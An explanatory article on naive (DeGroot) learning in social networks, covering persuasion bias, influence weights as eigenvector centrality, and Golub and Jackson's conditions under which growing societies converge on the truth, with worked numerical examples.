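# Whether naive learners in social networks become wise: influence, homophily and finite groups

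## What is naive learning, and what counts as becoming wise?

Naive learning is a model of how people who talk to one another form opinions about a factual question. Many people each start with a rough private estimate of one true value, such as the size of the coming harvest or the share of patients a drug will help. In each round, everyone hears the estimates of a few others and moves to some average of them. No new evidence arrives after the start, an assumption that matters a great deal for small groups. The question is whether these people end up near the truth.

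Together, the learners hold enough information to get close to the truth. If their errors are independent and not biased high or low, most of them cancel in a plain average. This is the law of large numbers. When each of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ², their average has an error variance of σ²/n, so the average of a hundred people's estimates typically has a tenth of the error of one person's estimate. This effect is popularly called the wisdom of crowds, and its stock example is a contest to guess the dressed weight of an ox at a Plymouth livestock show. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, found that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 lb, while the true weight was 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some mistakes in the data and found that the mean guess matched the true weight exactly.

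Galton's competitors wrote their guesses on separate cards, and one man with access to every card did the calculations. Naive learners have no one who sees every guess. Each hears from only some of the others, and any averaging happens through their conversations, where one person's guess may travel by many routes and another's by few. Averaging also cannot remove an error that everyone shares, but the standard model assumes there is no such error.

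### The averaging rule

The economists Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, set the model up as follows. There are n people and a true value μ. Person i starts with a signal, a noisy private observation, and adopts it as a first opinion:

p_i(0) = μ + e_i

where the errors e_i are independent and have mean zero. A trust matrix T records who listens to whom. Its entry T_ij is the weight that person i puts on person j's opinion, zero if i does not listen to j, and each row sums to 1. Attention can run one way only, as it does between a newsreader and a viewer. In every round each person replaces his or her opinion with the weighted average that the row prescribes, which in matrix form is

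p(t) = T p(t−1), and therefore p(t) = Tᵗ p(0).

The weights stay the same for ever. Nobody comes to trust a neighbour more or less because of what the neighbour has said.

Suppose three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, are connected in a line, and the true value is 60. Ben hears both of the others, while Ann and Cal hear only Ben. Each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and every opinion they hear. The rows of the trust matrix are then (1/2, 1/2, 0) for Ann, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for Ben and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for Cal. Their signals are 42, 72 and 66, respectively.

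| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | 42 | 72 | 66 |
| After round 1 | 57 | 60 | 69 |
| After round 2 | 58.5 | 62 | 64.5 |

In round 1 Ann moves to (42 + 72)/2 = 57, Ben to (42 + 72 + 66)/3 = 60 and Cal to (72 + 66)/2 = 69. In round 2 they apply the same weights to the new numbers: Ann gets (57 + 60)/2 = 58.5, Ben (57 + 60 + 69)/3 = 62 and Cal (60 + 69)/2 = 64.5. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks from 30 to 12 to 6. If they carry on, their opinions approach a consensus of about 61.7.

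The opinions in some groups never settle. For example, if two people each simply adopt the other's last opinion, they will swap opinions for ever. But if everyone's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through others, the group will reach a consensus as long as at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion.

### Why the rule is naive

In the table, Ben's opinion after round 1 was 60, the plain average of all three signals, so he already had everything the group knew. He moved away from 60 in round 2 because he treated Ann's 57 and Cal's 69 as new information, although each was an average that gave half the weight to his own signal of 72. His opinion after round 2 therefore gave a weight of 5/18 to Ann's signal, 5/18 to Cal's and 8/18 to his own.

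Round 1 itself is perfectly defensible. Suppose the signals follow normal distributions and person i credits person j's signal with a precision π_ij, precision being the inverse of the variance. Bayes' rule for independent signals then tells i to take a weighted average with weights

T_ij = π_ij / (π_i1 + π_i2 + … + π_in),

which is exactly a row of a trust matrix. (The precisions are i's own beliefs about the others and may be wrong. Ann, Ben and Cal behave as if everyone they hear were equally well informed.) The trouble starts in round 2, because the opinions are no longer independent and the formula still treats them as if they were.

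DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, called this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. They concluded that a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected he or she is, as well as on how accurate. Ben is no better informed than Ann or Cal, but his signal ends up counting for more because he sits in the middle.

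The double counting comes in two forms. In the first, which is Ben's case, a person hears his own earlier opinion come back from others. Engineers call this data incest. In the second, called redundancy neglect, a person listens to several neighbours who all got their view from the same source, and counts that source several times.

### What a Bayesian agent would have to do

A Bayesian agent draws the correct probabilistic inference from everything it observes, including repeated information. This is easy for three people in a row. Ann hears 72 from Ben and then 60. If she knows that Ben's 60 is the equal average of three signals, she can work out that the one she has not heard is 3 × 60 − 42 − 72 = 66. She then moves to 60 and stays there. Cal can recover Ann's 42 in the same way, and Ben stays at 60 after round 1. Within two rounds, all three reach the best estimate that the group's information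 allows.

Even here Ann has to know whom Ben listens to, what weights he uses, and that his second number is an honest average of first impressions. In a larger network, her neighbours make similar inferences from other people's reports before making their own, and she has to reason about all of those inferences.

Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, studied how much computation Bayesian agents need to learn from one another's reports. In their model, each agent receives one private signal about which of several possible states of the world is the true one, then in every round announces either a best guess or a full set of probabilities. The first two rounds are simple. Each agent first reports based on her own signal, then adds up the evidence in her neighbours' reports, which are still independent. After that, she must work out which combinations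 of everybody's signals could have produced the reports she has seen. The natural method is to list every combination and remove the impossible ones as reports arrive. With fifty people and yes-or-no signals, the list starts with 2⁵⁰ entries, more than a quadrillion.

A better method is unlikely to make the Bayesian agent's calculation manageable in general. Hązła and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-hard by the second revision, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known. Even telling whether she should be almost certain of one answer or almost certain of its opposite is NP-hard. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These results concern the worst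 case. The proofs use networks constructed to be difficult, and the 2017 paper also describes kinds of network in which the calculation stays manageable. The Bayesian agent is still an implausible model of a person in a village or an office, and she serves mostly as a benchmark for what people could have learned from the information.

That is one argument for studying a simple rule, but it does not show that this simple rule is the right one. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey for mathematicians, point out that both sides appeal to Occam's razor. Those who favour rules of thumb say that a simple rule is a weaker assumption than perfect rationality. Bayesians answer that a modeller who is free to choose the rule can reverse-engineer any result. The Bayesian reply has some force, and only evidence on how people actually revise their opinions can answer it.

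### Where the rule came from

The averaging rule began as a theory of power, in a 1956 model by the social psychologist John French of how members of a group move one another's opinions. According to Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), French placed opinion on a single measurable scale and defined A's power over B as the greatest force A can exert on B's opinion minus the greatest resistance B can put up. The mathematician Frank Harary studied when such a group becomes unanimous, in a chapter of Cartwright's collection *Studies in Social Power* (1959). The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the model its general form in 1974, and the rule is now usually called DeGroot updating. Mossel and Tamuz describe his contribution as applying standard results about Markov chains, which move at random from state to state with fixed probabilities, to people instead of states.

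French wanted to describe how groups behave, while DeGroot wanted to say how a group *should* reach agreement. In 1981 the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner built a theory of rational consensus on the same arithmetic, using the weights to express respect for other people's expertise. Their main argument, based on consistency, is that someone who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. Once everyone grants the others some respect, repeated averaging brings the whole group to one number.

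Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, accept that a person who trusts a dissenting colleague has a reason to move towards the colleague's view. They see no reason to repeat the step, because after one round of pooling the only new fact is that the others have moved too, and continuing to pool counts the same evidence twice. This double counting is persuasion bias, here an objection to repeated pooling as an ideal of rationality.

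A defender of the model can say that the weights measure knowledge of the subject in round 1, skill at recognising who knows the subject in round 2, and skill at recognising those recognisers in round 3. Martini and colleagues reply that nobody could keep such assessments in mind for long. They also cite research on expert judgment in which perceived expertise mostly fails to track actual performance, which makes it hard to read a trust matrix as a table of true precisions. They would keep the model for disagreements with no fact at stake, such as where a group of friends should have dinner.

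This criticism seems right if the rule is judged as a standard of rationality. It leaves open the practical question of whether people who count their evidence badly might still end up close to the truth.

### Two senses of success

The natural way to judge a group of fixed size is to compare the expected error of its consensus with the lowest expected error its signals allow. If all signals are equally precise, the best estimate is the plain average, with error variance σ²/n. Ann, Ben and Cal's consensus is a weighted average of their signals, with influence weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 respectively. Its error variance is (4 + 9 + 4)σ²/49, or about 0.347σ², compared with 0.333σ² for the plain average. Double counting therefore raises the error variance by about 4 per cent.

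Exact optimality is very rare, however. Golub and Jackson note that in DeMarzo and colleagues' analysis, a group of fixed size makes the best use of its information only if the weights satisfy a condition that the slightest change would break. Similarly, Mossel and Tamuz show that for yes-or-no questions, the consensus is most likely to fall on the right side when every signal counts equally.

Golub and Jackson's own standard is looser in one way and more demanding in another. They consider a sequence of societies, one for each size n, each with its own trust matrix, and let every society talk until its opinions have settled at the limits p_i(∞). The sequence is wise if

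max over i of |p_i(∞) − μ| → 0 in probability as n → ∞.

Societies are wise if, for any margin of error, the chance that even one person's final belief misses the truth by more than that margin shrinks to zero as the societies grow. A wise society may waste some of its information, as long as the loss becomes negligible when there are enough people. The definition also requires every signal's variance to be above some fixed floor, so that a society doesn't count as wise just because a few people know the answer almost perfectly.

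If everybody listens to everybody equally, one round gives each person the plain average of all the signals, and the law of large numbers makes the sequence of growing networks wise. If everybody, including one particular person, listens only to that person, they all adopt that person's signal, and adding more people does not reduce its error. Most networks lie between these extremes, and whether they become wise depends on whether any one person's influence stays large as the society grows.

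The definition of wisdom takes two limits, and their order matters. The number of rounds goes to infinity first, then the number of people. Consider a ring in which each person repeatedly averages their own opinion equally with those of their two neighbors. After ten rounds, an opinion can contain at most 21 signals, the person's own and those of ten people in each direction, however large the ring is. Adding people therefore never drives the error to zero if the number of rounds is fixed. If the averaging continues indefinitely, by symmetry everyone's opinion converges to the plain average of all the signals, so the sequence of growing rings is wise. The definition puts no limit on how long this takes, and in a ring of a million people it takes a very long time.

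## How much does each person's first opinion weigh in the final consensus?

A first opinion can have a fixed weight in the consensus only if the group reaches one, and two people who keep swapping different opinions never do. Suppose Dora starts at 42 and Eli at 72. Eli copies Dora's opinion each round, but Dora gives a weight of one tenth to her own current opinion and nine tenths to his. After one round she is at 69 and he is at 42. After two she is at 44.7 and he is at 69. They still alternate in who is higher, but the gap between them shrinks by a tenth each round, from 30 to 27 to 24.3, and after 44 rounds less than 1 per cent of it remains. If Dora gives her own opinion a weight of w, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − w, so any positive weight leads to consensus, although a tiny one takes a long time.

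### When opinions settle

Dora and Eli swap opinions endlessly because they never both hold part of Dora's first opinion at the same time. Eli holds it after every odd round, and Dora holds it after every even one. If Dora keeps some of her own opinion, that part stays with her for an extra round and mixes with what Eli sends her.

In a strongly connected network, opinions settle whatever people's first opinions are if and only if the network is aperiodic. Golub and Jackson start from this standard fact about Markov chains. A cycle is a path that leads from a person to someone they listen to, and so on, until it returns to the first person. Its length is the number of steps. A network is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. Every cycle in Dora and Eli's network has even length, so their network is periodic. A person who listens to themselves creates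 a cycle of length 1, so one such person makes the whole network aperiodic.

Nobody has to listen to themselves for this to happen. In Golub and Jackson's three-person example, Dora splits her attention equally between Eli and a third person, Fay, while Eli copies Dora and Fay copies Eli:

T = (0, 1/2, 1/2; 1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0), with one row per person.

One cycle runs from Dora to Eli and back, with length 2, and another runs from Dora to Fay to Eli and back, with length 3. No whole number above 1 divides both lengths, so opinions settle. If Fay copies Dora instead of Eli, every cycle has an even length and the swapping returns. For example, if Dora starts at 40 and the others at 70 and 100, Dora moves to 85 and the others to 40. Then Dora moves to 40 and the others to 85, and they keep swapping forever. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social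 Networks. Part I*, note that opinions in a periodic, strongly connected network oscillate from almost every starting point. The exceptions are coincidences, such as everyone agreeing at the start.

Aperiodicity is enough because it guarantees that after some number of rounds, k, everyone's opinion puts positive weight on everyone's first opinion. Let ε be the smallest of these weights. After k rounds, even the highest opinion puts a weight of at least ε on the lowest first opinion, so the highest opinion has fallen by at least ε times the original gap between highest and lowest. By the same reasoning, the lowest opinion has risen by at least as much. The gap is then at most 1 − 2ε times its original size, and every further k rounds shrink it by at least that factor again. In the original three-person example, k is 5 and ε is 1/8, so five rounds always remove at least a quarter of the gap.

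### Groups that listen only to themselves

People often listen to others who don't listen back, so a network may not be strongly connected. The final opinions then depend on its closed groups, whose members listen to nobody outside the group. Golub and Jackson look at minimal closed groups, which contain no smaller closed group. Each behaves as a separate society, whose opinions settle if it is aperiodic, and two such groups will usually settle on different numbers. Everyone outside these groups ends up at a weighted average of the groups' final opinions.

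Suppose one closed group settles at 50 and another at 80. Hal, who belongs to neither, gives weight 1/2 to himself, 1/3 to a member of the first group and 1/6 to a member of the second. His final opinion h satisfies h = h/2 + 50/3 + 80/6, so h = 60. His own first opinion doesn't affect the result, because he halves its weight in every round and nobody in the closed groups listens to him. People outside the closed groups have no influence on anyone's final opinion.

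The whole network therefore reaches a consensus from every starting point exactly when it has just one smallest closed group and that group is aperiodic, as Proskurnikov and Tempo set out. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) gives an equivalent test, which is that some power of the trust matrix has a column with no zeros. This means that after some number of rounds, at least one person's first opinion has influenced everyone's current opinion.

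### Deriving the influence weights

Every opinion in every round is a weighted average of the first opinions, with weights that come from a row of Tᵗ. When the group reaches a consensus, all the rows approach the same row, s = (s_1, …, s_n). Its entries are the influence weights, and the consensus is

s p(0) = s_1 p_1(0) + s_2 p_2(0) + … + s_n p_n(0).

To find s, imagine starting the clock one round late. The opinions after round 1 are T p(0), and if the group treats these as its first opinions, it still ends at the same place. So

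s p(0) = s T p(0),

and this has to hold whatever the first opinions were. Take the case where person i starts at 1 and everyone else at 0. The left side is then s_i, and the right side is the sum over all j of s_j T_ji. Doing this for each person in turn gives

s_i = s_1 T_1i + s_2 T_2i + … + s_n T_ni for every i, or s = sT.

Whenever the network reaches a consensus, this equation has exactly one solution whose weights sum to 1. That solution, s, is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1.

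Your influence is the sum of your listeners' influence, each multiplied by the share of attention that the listener gives you. You count as one of your own listeners if you put weight on your own opinion. A person is therefore influential if influential people trust him or her. Although each person's influence depends on other people's, only one set of numbers satisfies the definition.

In the three-person example, only Eli listens to Dora, and he gives her all his attention, so s_Dora = s_Eli. Only Dora listens to Fay, with half of her attention, so s_Fay = s_Dora/2. The weights must sum to 1, so they are 2/5 for Dora, 2/5 for Eli and 1/5 for Fay. If Dora, Eli and Fay start with opinions of 40, 70 and 100, the consensus is (2 × 40 + 2 × 70 + 100)/5 = 64, while the plain average is 70.

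| | Dora | Eli | Fay | Average with weights 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | 40 | 70 | 100 | 64 |
| After round 1 | 85 | 40 | 70 | 64 |
| After round 2 | 55 | 85 | 40 | 64 |
| After round 3 | 62.5 | 55 | 85 | 64 |
| After round 4 | 70 | 62.5 | 55 | 64 |
| After round 5 | 58.75 | 70 | 62.5 | 64 |

The individual opinions change from round to round, but their average with the weights s, shown in the last column, stays the same because s = sT. That average must therefore be the number on which they finally agree.

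Dora and Eli have equal influence on the consensus, although Eli gets more attention. He gets half of Dora's attention and all of Fay's, while Dora gets only Eli's. But attention from an influential person counts for more, and Fay has little influence. Eli's full attention therefore gives Dora as much influence as Dora's and Fay's attention together give Eli.

Mossel and Tamuz also describe the weights using a random walk. The walk starts at any person and repeatedly steps to someone the current person listens to, with probabilities equal to the trust weights. The starting person's opinion after t rounds is the expected first opinion of whoever the walk has reached after t steps. After many steps, the probability that the walk is at person i no longer depends on where it started and equals that person's influence weight.

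### The same equation in other fields

Sociologists were interested in these scores, called eigenvector centrality, before anyone applied them to learning. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, compares the idea to high school, where the cool kids are the ones the cool kids pay attention to. According to *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), the earliest known proposal came from Seeley, who took a table of which children in a group liked which others, scaled each child's row to sum to 1, and solved the same equation. The usual eigenvector centrality, as Proskurnikov and Tempo point out, skips the scaling, so a link from someone who listens to a hundred people counts as much as one from someone who listens to two.

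Google's PageRank also belongs to this family. Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, traces its history back to Seeley's model of 1949 and others. A web page with q outgoing links gives each of them a weight of 1/q, just as a person might divide attention equally among q acquaintances. A page's score is the sum of the scores of the pages that link to it, multiplied by these weights. Under this rule alone, a closed group of pages that link only to one another would absorb the score of every page that leads into it. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who invented the method, solved this by imagining a surfer who follows a link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a page at random. PageRank scores are therefore the influence weights of a society in which everyone spreads at least 15 per cent of their attention evenly over the whole population. Naive learners don't spread their attention this way,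 so a closed group in their network keeps all its influence.

### Mutual links and equal attention

One special case needs no equations to solve. Suppose that all links are mutual and that everyone divides attention equally among the people he or she is linked to. Write d_i for person i's number of links and D for the sum of these numbers over everyone. Then

s_i = d_i / D.

If each person j linked to i has influence d_j/D and gives i a share 1/d_j of it, then each link contributes 1/D to i's influence. Person i has d_i links, so they contribute d_i/D in total, which matches the formula.

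The formula still works if everyone also listens to themselves, as long as each person counts as one of their own links. Ann, Ben and Cal, who stood in a line in the previous section, have 2, 3 and 2 links by this count, so their weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

Your friends' popularity drops out of the formula because two effects cancel exactly. A friend with a hundred links has ten times the influence of a friend with ten, but gives you a tenth as much attention.

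When attention runs one way, a person's influence can depend on who listens to them as well as on how many people do. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment on a four-person network that DeMarzo and colleagues had used as an example. Person 1 hears only person 4, person 2 hears 1 and 3, person 3 hears all the others, and person 4 hears 1 and 3. If everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and to each one they hear, the influence weights of persons 1 to 4 are about 38, 7, 19 and 36 per cent. Persons 3 and 4 each have two listeners apart from themselves, yet person 4 has almost twice the influence. The difference comes mainly from person 1, whom everyone else hears. He gives half of his attention to person 4, which supplies 19 of person 4's 36 percentage points. As Golub remarks,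 one link from a highly central person can be enough to make someone central.

A person's influence also depends on how much weight they give other people's opinions. If, in a group of two, Dora gives Eli's opinion a weight of 10 per cent and Eli gives hers 30 per cent, the equation s = sT yields influence weights of 3/4 for Dora and 1/4 for Eli. Dora has three times Eli's influence because she gives his opinion a third of the weight he gives hers.

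### Position and accuracy

The equation s = sT doesn't include the accuracy of anyone's signal, so accuracy can affect influence only through the trust matrix, if people know who is well informed and listen accordingly. Suppose Ann's signal has an error variance of σ²/9 and Ben's and Cal's have σ², but nobody, including Ann, knows this. Their influence weights are still 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the consensus has an error variance of about 0.27σ². Ann started with 0.11σ², so she ends up with a worse estimate than she had on her own. Weighting the three signals optimally would have reduced the variance to 0.09σ².

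Suppose all three know the true precisions and set their weights by the Bayesian formula for round 1. With mutual links, a person's influence is then proportional to their own precision multiplied by the total precision of everyone they hear, including themselves. The degree formula is the case where all precisions are equal. If Ben's and Cal's precision is 1 and Ann's is 9, the products are 9 × 10 = 90 for Ann, 1 × 11 = 11 for Ben and 1 × 2 = 2 for Cal, so their shares are about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. The ideal shares would be 82, 9 and 9. Influence now depends on accuracy, as DeMarzo and colleagues would expect, but also on connections. Ben and Cal are equally well informed, but Ben has more than five times Cal's influence because he talks to Ann and Cal does not.

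## When does a large society converge on the truth?

Ben's extra influence costs his group of three very little, about 4 per cent in error variance. In a large society the cost of a position like his can be much greater, because everyone else's errors cancel out and his does not. Golub and Jackson proved that a persistently large influence weight is the only thing that can stop a growing society from becoming wise. In symbols, a sequence of societies is wise if and only if

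max over i of s_i(n) → 0 as n → ∞,

where s_i(n) is person i's influence weight in the society of n people.

### Proof

Each first opinion is the truth plus an error, p_i(0) = μ + e_i, and the influence weights sum to 1, so the consensus is μ + s_1e_1 + … + s_ne_n. Its expected error is zero. Because the errors are independent, its variance is

V = s_1²σ_1² + s_2²σ_2² + … + s_n²σ_n²,

where σ_i² is the variance of person i's signal. Number the people so that person 1 has the largest weight.

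Suppose s_1 tends to zero. Replacing every signal variance with the largest one, σ²_max, can only raise V. So can replacing one of the two factors in each s_i × s_i with s_1. This gives

V ≤ s_1 (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) σ²_max = s_1σ²_max,

so V tends to zero as well. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the consensus misses the truth by more than a margin m is at most V/m², which also tends to zero. If nobody has more than a thousandth of the influence, for example, the error variance is at most a thousandth of the largest signal variance.

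Now suppose s_1 does not tend to zero. Then it exceeds some fixed c > 0 in arbitrarily large societies. Dropping every term of V except the first gives V ≥ s_1²σ²_min, where σ²_min is the smallest signal variance, so V exceeds c²σ²_min in those societies.

The argument still has a gap, because the variance can stay high while errors become rarer. For example, a leader's signal might be exactly right except with probability 1/n², when it is off by n in either direction. Its variance is 1 for every n, yet the probability of an error goes to zero as n grows. Golub and Jackson exclude such cases by assuming that all signals lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The variance can then stay high only if the probability of a sizeable error does not shrink to zero.

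Golub describes the argument as a standard application of the law of large numbers. It is useful because it shows that the trust matrices alone determine whether the sequence is wise, provided the signals are independent, unbiased, within a fixed range and not arbitrarily precise.

The theorem also covers networks that are not strongly connected. Each of the smallest closed groups has its own influence weights, which sum to 1 within the group. For the society to be wise, the largest weight in any of these groups must tend to zero as the society grows. In a closed group of ten, someone always has at least a tenth of the influence. A country of a million people who talk only within groups of ten is therefore not wise, although the average opinion across all its groups would be very close to the truth.

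### A network with one hub

Suppose Hana exchanges opinions with everyone and the others talk only to her. Each person divides their attention equally among all the people they listen to, including themselves. Ann, Ben and Cal form the smallest interesting network of this kind, with Ben in Hana's place.

Counting each person's link to themselves, Hana has n links and each of the other n − 1 people has two. The total is 3n − 2, so Hana's influence weight is n/(3n − 2) and each other person's is 2/(3n − 2). If all the signals have variance σ², the error variance of the consensus is σ²(n² + 4(n − 1))/(3n − 2)².

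| People | Hana's influence | Error variance of the consensus | Error variance of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.347σ² | 0.333σ² |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.173σ² | 0.1σ² |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.117σ² | 0.01σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.333 | 0.111σ² | 0.000001σ² |

Hana's influence approaches 1/3 and the error variance approaches σ²/9. A million people who talk through her do no better than the average of nine independent estimates. Everyone else shares the other two thirds of the influence so widely that their errors cancel, but a third of Hana's error remains. If her signal is 12 too high, the consensus ends up about 4 too high.

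Whether a large society converges on the truth depends on how much weight people give to those with many links. In the model of *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023), people weight those they hear according to how many links each has, and changing that rule can make an unwise society wise or the reverse. If everyone in Hana's network of a thousand people weights the people they hear in inverse proportion to their number of links, her influence falls from 33 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, only twice that of anyone else, and the growing sequence of networks becomes wise. If they instead weight people in direct proportion to their links, her influence approaches 60 per cent.

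### How much popularity is too much?

When links are mutual and attention is equal, a person's influence is his or her share of all links, d_i/D, so Golub and Jackson's condition becomes

max over i of d_i/D → 0.

If nobody ever has more than 150 links, the largest influence weight is at most 150/n, so the society is wise. Very popular people don't prevent this, as long as their share of all links shrinks toward zero as the society grows.

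*Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (Bullo, Fagnani and Franci, 2019) applies the condition to Barabási and Albert's model of how networks grow. Newcomers arrive one at a time and link to a fixed number of existing members, choosing each with a probability proportional to the links that member already has. Popular members therefore attract more links, but the most popular member's links grow only like the square root of n, while the total grows like n, so the society is wise. If the probability instead rises more than proportionally with a member's links, one member ends up linked to a fixed fraction of the society while everyone else has only a few links, as in Hana's network, and the society is not wise.

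### Prominent groups

Most real attention is neither mutual nor equal, so counting links is not enough to tell whether a society will converge on the truth. Golub and Jackson therefore looked for network features that prevent convergence on the truth. The simplest is a small group that everyone hears, directly or through others.

A group B is prominent in t rounds if, after t rounds, the opinion of every person outside B puts positive total weight on the initial opinions of B's members. The smallest of these weights is B's prominence, π. For a growing sequence of societies, a family of groups contains one group B_n from each society. The family is uniformly prominent if there is some fixed α > 0 such that every B_n has a prominence of at least α after some number of rounds, which may differ between societies. The family is finite if its groups never exceed some fixed size. Without this limit,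 the condition would be trivial, because the whole society always counts as prominent.

Golub and Jackson proved that a sequence with a finite, uniformly prominent family is not wise. Since s = sT, it is also true that s = sTᵗ for any number of rounds. A group's influence is therefore the sum of everyone's influence, each multiplied by the weight that person's opinion puts on the group after t rounds. The outsiders have a total influence of 1 − s_B and put a weight of at least π on the group, so in a strongly connected network

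s_B ≥ π(1 − s_B), which gives s_B ≥ π/(1 + π).

At least one member has an influence of s_B/|B| or more, where |B| is the group's size. If π stays above α and the group stays small, that person's influence cannot tend to zero. In Hana's network, everyone gives her half their attention, so the bound is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, which equals the limit of her influence.

Suppose the truth is 60 and everyone in a very large network starts there except Hana, who starts at 72. After one round, she has adopted the crowd's opinion of about 60, but she has pulled the crowd to 66. In the next round, she moves to 66 and the crowd moves to 63. Opinions settle at 64. To bring everyone back to 60, Hana would need enough influence to undo her first effect completely, but with that much influence, her first effect would have been larger.

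The loss of accuracy can be small. Suppose everyone else in a country gives a total of 10 per cent of their attention to the same five commentators. The commentators' combined influence is then at least 1/11, so at least one of them has 1.8 per cent or more, however large the country. In the best case, the five share 1/11 equally, each other person's influence is negligible, and the error variance is σ²/605. Fifty million people can then be no more accurate than the average of 605 independent estimates. The country is not wise by the definition, but its typical error could be as small as 4 per cent of one person's, which is good enough for most purposes.

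The best case requires the commentators to listen to the public. If they listen only to one another, they form a closed group with all the influence, and the country's consensus is an average of their five signals.

### The leader and the followers

Golub and Jackson's example of a leader separates the attention a person receives from the attention they give. Each follower gives weight 1 − ε to the leader and ε to himself. The leader keeps 1 − δ for herself and spreads δ evenly over the followers.

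It helps to think of people as handing their influence on to those they listen to, in proportion to their attention. The equation s = sT means that everyone hands on exactly as much influence as he or she receives. The same is therefore true of any group, so the influence that flows out of a group to others equals the influence that flows in. For the leader, this gives

s_1δ = (1 − s_1)(1 − ε), so s_1 = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + δ).

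The number of followers doesn't appear in the formula.

| Weight each follower gives the leader | Weight the leader gives the followers | Leader's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

In the second row, each follower puts almost no weight on the leader's opinion, yet she has half the influence because she puts equally little weight on theirs. Opinions take longer to settle, but her influence depends only on the ratio of these two weights. If the followers' weight on the leader, 1 − ε, shrinks as the society grows, nobody is prominent after one round, but the society stays unwise as long as the leader's weight on the followers, δ, shrinks at the same rate.

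Suppose instead that δ stays at 1/2 and each follower gives the leader a weight of only 1/n. Her influence is then 2/(n + 2), and the society becomes wise even though each follower hears only the leader and themselves. This network has the same links as Hana's, so the link-counting test works only when people divide their attention equally.

### The chain

In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, nobody has many listeners. People stand in a ranked line, and everyone gives weight 1 − δ to the person directly above and δ to the person directly below. The person at the top gives the 1 − δ to herself instead, and the person at the bottom gives the δ to himself.

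Take δ = 0.2. The second person hands 0.8 of his influence up to the first, and she hands 0.2 of hers down to him. These flows must be equal, so she has four times his influence. The same applies to each pair of neighbours all the way down, so influence falls by a factor of four with every step:

75, 18.75, 4.7, 1.2 per cent, and so on.

The first person's influence stays at about 75 per cent however long the chain is. If every signal has variance σ², the error variance of the consensus is 0.6σ², so a chain of a million people does worse than two people who average their estimates.

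The first person has only one listener apart from herself. She has moderately more influence than he does, and he has the same advantage over the next person, so the advantage compounds down the chain. In a chain of a thousand, her initial opinion takes 999 rounds to reach the last person and about 1,700 to gain nearly its full weight there. Counting followers, or followers of followers, would not reveal her influence.

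Strictly speaking, she is prominent, because everyone's opinion eventually puts a weight of about 0.75 on hers and the definition doesn't limit the number of rounds. In a three-page version of their paper, Golub and Jackson therefore state that a sequence is wise if and only if it has no finite, uniformly prominent family. (This needs a small correction, since a sequence that alternates between hub networks and networks where everyone hears everyone is not wise, even though no small group is prominent in all of its societies.) The two-way version is little help in practice, because checking it requires studying the trust matrix after any number of rounds, which is as much work as finding the influence weights.

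### Balance and out-dispersion

Golub and Jackson wanted conditions that depend only on who listens to whom in a single round. T_{B,C} is the total attention that group B gives to group C, which is the sum of T_ij over all i in B and j in C. Bᶜ is everyone outside B.

Balance means that no small group receives vastly more attention from the rest of society than it gives back. Formally, there is a size limit j(n), which grows without bound but may do so as slowly as one likes, such that

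T_{Bᶜ,B} / T_{B,Bᶜ} stays below a constant as n grows

for every sequence of groups B_n with at most j(n) members. If each person received exactly as much attention as he or she gave, everyone would have the same influence, 1/n. Balance is a much looser version of this. The size limit has to grow, because for any fixed limit Golub and Jackson can find a society that meets the condition and is still unwise.

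Minimal out-dispersion means that small groups do not confine their attention to a tiny part of society. Formally, there are a number q and a weight r > 0 such that, if the groups B_n have at least q members but never exceed some fixed size, and the groups C_n come to include almost everyone (|C_n|/n → 1), then

T_{B_n,C_n} > r for all large enough n.

A sequence with both properties is wise. The proof supposes that a society has both and is still unwise, and follows the flow of influence. Rank the people by influence and let H be the top k of them. Influence weights sum to 1, so they must fall off quickly, and one can choose k so that it is a tiny fraction of society and k × s_k is close to zero. (If i × s_i stayed above some x at every rank i, the weights would be at least x, x/2, x/3 and so on, and for enough people their sum would exceed 1.)

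By out-dispersion, the top q people give a total attention of at least r to people outside H, so the influence flowing out of H is at least r × s_q. Each outsider has an influence of at most s_k. By balance, the outsiders' total attention to H is at most a constant c times the attention that H's k members give to outsiders, which is at most k. The influence flowing into H is therefore at most c × k × s_k. The two flows are equal, so r × s_q ≤ c × k × s_k. The right side tends to zero, so the influence of the person ranked q does too.

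At most q − 1 people can then remain influential. To keep their influence while everyone else's tended to zero, the m most influential people would have to receive an ever larger multiple of the attention they gave out. This would violate balance, so nobody remains influential.

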